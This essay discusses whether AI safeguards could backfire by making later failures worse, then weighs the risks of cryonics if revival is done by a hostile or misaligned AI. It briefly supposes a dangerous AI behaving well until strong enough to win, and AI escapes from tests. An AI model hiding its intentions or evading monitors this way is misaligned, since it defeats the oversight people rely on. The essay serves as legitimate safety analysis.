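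Mitigation means limiting the harm from a failure. It could defeat the argument even if a failure is certain, because a later failure would no longer have to be worse. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to spread. But they think it would do little against a final catastrophe, because some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone, and others are much harder to undo than to cause. For example, anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling them takes very fine control.

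They also argue that mitigation could do damage by making the date of a failure more variable. If harm is the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure in year 10 does harm of 100. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average harm is (25 + 225)/2, or 125. Mitigation would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the harm at each date by more than a fifth, which seems a modest requirement for a measure designed to reduce harm.

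They concede that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea. Handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them as she falls. Many AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk. A monitor may catch an AI before it does any harm, or cut the incident short once harm has begun.

### Looking past the first failure

The second premise uses the power of AI at its first failure as a guide to how badly everything will go. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a response they call holism, which is that we should consider all the consequences. They give an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 15 times as many people, but only because you prevented a smaller one, and the total number of deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

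Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village, but they reply that AI may be different, because losing the village might lead the town to improve its defences. AI that seems safe might also attract more funding, which would bring the final catastrophe sooner. They add that nobody can be sure the catastrophe will happen, since a superintelligent AI might ignore us.

This last point seems right, but it weakens their own argument. The first premise is only that some event will kill at least 10,000 people. If a final catastrophe is not certain, safeguards may make it less likely, and its expected harm again depends on its probability.

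Holists can also say that people learn from failures, and learn more from serious ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safeguards make one climb go worse, they make every climb go worse. But this assumes that what people learn on one climb doesn't help on the next, which is the point in dispute. Other holists say that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a dangerous gamble, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

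### Replies and warning shots

A commenter on *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objected that the paper leaves out the main safeguard people such as Yudkowsky want, which is to stop building more powerful AI. A pause doesn't fit the third premise, because it keeps AI from becoming more powerful while it lasts. It is like persuading the climber to stop at four feet. But Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as one policy their argument might support, so they may disagree with the commenter only slightly.

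*AI Survival Stories* makes a related argument that accidents might frighten humanity into banning dangerous AI, so preventing them has a hidden downside. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never meant to prove that alignment will fail, only to give reasons to think its success less likely. Even the pessimist in their table gives humanity a 34% chance of survival, so someone who accepts these figures can't treat a final catastrophe as certain.

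Sterri and Skjelbred say that preventing minor accidents teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones. If so, safeguards used today also lower the failure rate in later years, as in the last row of the table. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they support making use of accidents, but not causing or allowing them.

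Early failures may not teach much. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a dangerous AI might behave well until it is strong enough to win, leaving no minor failure to learn from. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, expects any warnings to be unclear, and compares AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but don't realise that mercury is the cause. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* finds it quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response. If these doubts are right, letting AI fail early would cause harm and bring little benefit.

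### What evidence would settle it?

The dispute is mainly about how fast the chance of failure falls and how fast the harm from a failure grows. Direct evidence about catastrophes will come too slowly to measure either. For example, ten years without a catastrophe would be 63% likely if the yearly chance started at 10% and fell by a fifth each year, and 35% likely if it stayed at 10%, which is a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

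Smaller failures, such as escapes from tests, happen more often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A: An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) describes a framework for monitoring the warning signs of lost control. As with incident databases, researchers would also need to know the number of uses and apply the same definition of failure to every generation of AI. If failures per use fell by half with each generation while the average harm per failure rose by half, expected harm per use would fall by a quarter. If use also doubled, total expected harm would rise by half.

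Researchers would also need to find out what the safeguards contributed, which is hard if companies protect their most powerful systems best. They could get better evidence by comparing equally capable systems with and without a safeguard, and by checking whether the safeguard led the company to build or release a stronger system sooner. *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such side effects precisely enough to say whether a given safety measure does more good than harm. That doubt may be justified for measures with small benefits, but a safeguard that cuts the chance of failure to a fifth is worth having unless it also makes failures at least five times as bad, and researchers may be able to rule that out with rough estimates.

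## If someone is revived in the far future, what kind of future is it likely to be?

Refusing cryonics can work like a safeguard that prevents mostly mild failures. Someone who refuses it may be less likely to wake up in a terrible future but more likely, if they do wake up, to be in one.

Cryonics means preserving the bodies or brains of people who have legally died, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Story (2024) reports in *Cryonics* that hundreds of people are in storage and thousands more intend to join them, and that it costs $80,000 or more, which life insurance usually covers. Nobody yet knows how to revive them. If one of them is revived, someone must have had the means and a motive to do it, so the kind of future that person is likely to wake up in depends on who would have wanted to revive them.

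### Who would bother?

Yudkowsky's *You Only Live Twice* urges readers to sign up for cryonics, partly out of hope for the future. He writes that people no longer accept slavery and infant deaths as part of some larger plan, as they once did. He hopes that later generations will value a preserved person's life more than that person now dares to. He doesn't promise this, but says that if the world were heading for a future in which people threw away lives they could easily save, he would try to change that.

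Some supporters of cryonics add an argument from cost. Reviving someone would probably be more expensive than raising a new human, so a society that only wanted workers or profit would have cheaper ways to get them. The people who paid for revival would mostly do so out of moral duty or an interest in history.

This argument depends on likelihood ratios and can be strong. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a caring future that revives 80% of preserved people, and a 50% chance of an indifferent one that revives one in 1,000. A preserved person who wakes up can be 99% sure that the future is a caring one, even though an indifferent one was five times as likely beforehand.

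But the argument only rules out revivers who are deterred by the cost. An interest in history is a weaker guarantee of good treatment than moral duty, because a historian or scientist may want to study the revived person whether or not that person agrees. Revival might also become so cheap that the cost no longer deters anyone.

### Story's trap

Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics in a book in 1964, argued that people have nothing to lose by it, because at worst they stay dead, as they would have anyway, and at best they get a long new life.

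Story objects that revived people could end up worse off than dead. He defines a trap as a situation in which someone's life is permanently no longer worth living and they can't end it. For example, future humans or a superintelligent AI might keep a revived person alive for agonising research. Or a technology company might run the person's mind in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed and forbid residents to leave because they are profitable. Fifty years of operation would then feel like 500,000 years of tedium.

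Some reply that a society advanced enough to revive people would also be morally advanced, but Story answers that nobody can know this, and that traps can arise even if everyone means well. In an earlier essay, *Cryonics*, Story (2022) imagines someone who can't adapt to a radically unfamiliar society that prohibits suicide. The organisations that now look after preserved people care about their interests, but somebody else may be in charge by the time revival is possible.

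Story doesn't estimate how likely a trap is. He doesn't need to, because any realistic chance of one refutes the claim that cryonics carries no risk. He accepts that cryonics might still be a good bet despite the risk.

### An AI with purposes of its own

A bad reviver could be a misaligned AI. The LessWrong post *annabelle s shortform* suggests that cryonics becomes a worse bet as the risk from AI grows. Most catastrophes would destroy preserved people along with everyone else. If preserved people did survive, their reviver would be increasingly likely to be a misaligned superintelligence that wanted to use humans, perhaps for trade.

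A commenter who has signed up for cryonics replied that preservation damages the brain, so an AI seeking human minds could more easily scan living people. This is a good reply unless the AI has already killed everyone, in which case the preserved brains may be the only ones left.

The AI that stores people need not be the one that revives them. *planning for preservation in the age of ai*, by a writer whom the preservation company Nectome hired, suggests that even an uncaring AI might keep preserved humans to sell to aliens. If the aliens were benevolent, those people might wake up to good lives. Both this suggestion and the scenario it answers are very speculative. A misaligned AI might also leave the preserved people where they are, in which case they lose nothing by having signed up.

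### What refusing does

Suppose a woman turns down cryonics and also asks that nobody bring her back by other means, such as having an AI reconstruct her from her digital records. Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher who writes about existential risk and life extension, has pointed out that she will then be revived only by someone who ignores her wishes. He thinks many of the futures in which that happens would be very bad.

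To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance of a benevolent future that is able to revive people and a 1% chance of a hostile one. Otherwise, nobody revives anyone. The benevolent future would revive her with probability 0.8 if she is preserved, and the hostile one with probability 0.5. If she refuses, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1. (A benevolent reviver might lose the record of her refusal, or overrule it out of kindness.)

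| | If she is preserved | If she refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of benevolent revival | 8% | 0.1% |
| Chance of hostile revival | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of any revival | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| Hostile share of revivals | 6% | 50% |

Turchin is right about the share of hostile futures among those in which a person is revived. Among futures able to revive her, the odds of a hostile one rather than a benevolent one start at 1 to 10. If she has refused revival, a hostile future is ten times as likely as a benevolent one to revive her anyway, so the odds become even if she wakes up.

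But refusing also cuts her chance of hostile revival from 0.5% to 0.1%. The hostile share of revivals rises only because refusing prevents nearly all the benevolent ones. If benevolent revivers respected every refusal, the hostile share would be 100%, but her chance of hostile revival would still be 0.1%.

### Why the choice should turn on the totals

Count staying dead as 0, benevolent revival as 1 and hostile revival as −B, where B is how many times worse than death hostile revival is, on the scale set by the benefit of the good kind. The expected values are:

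preserved: 0.08 − 0.005 × B

refused: 0.001 − 0.001 × B

Preservation is better if B is less than about 20. Someone who thinks hostile revival is five times as bad as benevolent revival is good should sign up, and someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad should refuse.

If she used the shares instead, she would compare the average value of a revival in each case, and she would choose preservation however large B was. With B at 100, that choice would make the outcome she fears most five times as likely. The shares leave out the cases in which she stays dead, which a person who refuses revival is trying to make more likely.

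An objection to Turchin in an online discussion illustrates the problem with a person who faces ten minutes of agony and then death, but has the option of adding trillions of years of very slightly milder agony. Accepting would improve the average moment of the rest of the person's life, but it would obviously be a much worse fate.

The share is instead the right number to use if she wakes up and hasn't yet seen who revived her. She should then think there is a 6% chance that the reviver is hostile if she was preserved, and a 50% chance if she refused. She can also use these figures now to plan what she would do on waking.

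The totals should also include Story's well-intentioned traps. If 1 in 20 benevolent revivals ended in such a trap, and the trap was as bad as hostile revival, a preserved person's chance of a terrible outcome would rise from 0.5% to 0.9%. Preservation would then be better only if B was less than about 9.

### When would the share be the right guide?

Turchin thinks that only the share matters. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) sets out the assumptions that could support this view. One is that reality is so large that some version of you survives every danger. Space might be vast enough to contain exact copies of you, or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics might be correct, so that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Another assumption is that the survival of such a version counts as your own. A copy in a distant galaxy would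 count if identity requires only the same information, but if it requires an unbroken chain of causes, only versions in branches that grow out of your present self would count.

You would also have to care only about what you will experience and give no weight to worlds without you. On these assumptions, you can't choose to stay dead. Refusing cryonics changes only which kind of survival you should expect, and the 50% becomes alarming.

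Turchin illustrates the role of preferences with a man called Bob, who has a 10% chance of winning $1,000 in a lottery. A friend kills him in his sleep if he loses, so he wakes up only where he has won. If Bob ignores the worlds without him, he has gained a certain $1,000. But Turchin says that a mother who needed the money for her child's treatment would not want to play, because in nine-tenths of the worlds the child would have neither the treatment nor a mother. (He warns readers not to try anything like this, since they would probably end up dead or seriously injured.)

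He applies the same reasoning to cryonics. If cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working, and his chance of living to 2100 without it is one in a million, then it accounts for about 99.9% of the futures in which he is alive in 2100. He gives the assumptions as a whole a 50% chance of being true, and so raises his estimate of the chance that cryonics will work from 0.1% to 50%. The same method can make bad outcomes look likely. He thinks an AI that tortures people forever is improbable but could be one of the most likely ways to survive almost forever in human form.

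Mallah (2009) argues in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* that this confuses a share with an amount. He uses "measure" to mean the amount of consciousness that has a certain experience. When some copies of a person die, the survivors make up a larger share of the copies that remain, but their measure doesn't grow. He asks us to imagine that the unlucky copies take several minutes to die. Everyone would agree that this is bad, and the survivors end up no better off than if the deaths had been instant.

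Mallah also gives evidence against the idea that people always survive from their own point of view. If they did, almost all of their experience would come at enormous ages, so it would be very surprising to find yourself at an ordinary one. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) reports that most recent discussions reject this kind of immortality, even those by people who accept many worlds. Turchin and Miller (2025) find that anyone who believes in this immortality and thinks an AI catastrophe is likely must reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning to estimate what most likely saved them.

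Turchin has two arguments against using totals. The first is that your measure shrinks enormously every second as the world branches, and you don't care. But Mallah points out that the branches divide up the original measure, so their total stays the same unless you die in some of them.

The second is that using totals would make forgetting worthwhile. If two people differ only in one memory and both lose it, Turchin counts them as the same person, with twice the measure. Forgetting a kilobit of personal information could multiply your measure by about 10^300, which would imply that you ought to damage your memory on purpose. I think this is a problem only for someone who wants as many minds as possible to count as "me". Forgetting adds no experience to the world, so someone who cares about how much good or bad experience there is has nothing to gain from it.

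Mallah concedes that no preference is correct or incorrect in itself. Someone who doesn't care how much of their future survives, as long as some of it does, can consistently choose by the share. He says the advocates he talked to turned out not to have this preference.

The number of copies also matters. Suppose a hostile AI would make 100 copies of each person it revived, while a benevolent reviver would make only one. On the self-indication assumption described earlier, a preserved person who woke up should now be 86% sure that the reviver was hostile, rather than 6%. If she cares equally about every copy, preservation would be worthwhile only if hostile revival were less than about a fifth as bad for each copy as benevolent revival is good.

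### Would hostile revival be pointless?

Some people doubt that a hostile AI would revive anyone. If it wanted victims, it could use the billions of people already alive or create new ones, without developing a difficult technology to revive a few preserved brains.

This is a good reason to think that revival for the sake of cruelty is unlikely, but it is a weaker reply to Story, whose revivers want knowledge or money and don't care about the harm. A person from the 21st century might be a rare source of information about the past, and newly created people could not replace her.

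Turchin's *You only live twice* (a separate work from Yudkowsky's essay) suggests that benevolent AIs would far outnumber malevolent ones across the universe. If benevolent futures in the example were 1,000 times as likely as hostile ones, instead of ten times, about 1% of a refuser's revivals would be hostile. The paradox of refusing depends on hostile revivers being reasonably common and ignoring people's wishes.

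### Would it be you?

Another reply is that the revived person would be somebody else. If preservation destroys identity, neither a hostile nor a benevolent AI could revive you, which removes the reason to sign up as well as the reason to be afraid. But somebody would still suffer in the hostile future, and a person who cares about others would have to take that suffering into account.

Yudkowsky argues that successful cryonics would preserve whatever a night's sleep preserves. People who think identity is just a pattern of information will find this easy to accept, but he says others can accept it too, since a reviver could in principle put the same atoms back in their old places.

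Reconstruction from records is more doubtful. The writer for Nectome thinks an AI might build only a shallow imitation of the writer's grandfather, who believed he was the grandfather and whom the family couldn't tell from the real man. If that is right, refusing preservation reduces the chance of hostile revival to zero rather than 0.1%. It also reduces the chance of benevolent revival to zero, and preservation is better if B is less than 16.

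### Leaving instructions

People who choose preservation can try to reduce the risk of hostile revival while keeping the benefits. Nectome says it will cremate clients who have asked for this if a malicious AI or hostile people threaten to seize their remains. If this worked in half of the hostile futures, a preserved person's chance of hostile revival would fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. Even if false alarms also destroyed one in ten of the people whom benevolent futures would have revived, preservation would be better for values of B up to about 47, instead of 20.

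One half may be too optimistic. Like the emergency plan at Fukushima, the instructions have to work when they are hardest to carry out. The company would have to recognise the danger while it still controlled the remains, and an AI that wanted them would have no reason to warn it. The commenter who replied to annabelle wouldn't trust a cryonics company to follow such instructions unless they personally knew someone there who had promised to.

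### How much of this is guesswork?

All the probabilities in the example are invented, and there is little evidence to replace them with. The Cryonics Society, which promotes the practice, describes surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median 40% chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median 25% chance of eventual revival. These figures are about whether revival is possible, not who would do it.

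*Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*, a forum post, gives a 95% chance that someone will revive a preserved person into a pleasant society if the earlier steps succeed, and about 23% for the whole sequence. The 95% is a personal guess and may well be too high.

The table varies only the probability of a hostile future and keeps the rest of the original example.

| Probability of a hostile future able to revive people | Hostile share if preserved | Hostile share if refused | Preservation is better if B is below |
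| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 9% | about 200 |
| 1% | 6% | 50% | about 20 |
| 5% | 24% | 83% | about 4 |

Nobody has the evidence to decide between these rows, and B is no easier to estimate. Story points out that living in the distant future would probably change what people want as well as what they know. Someone from 400 BCE could not have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would be.
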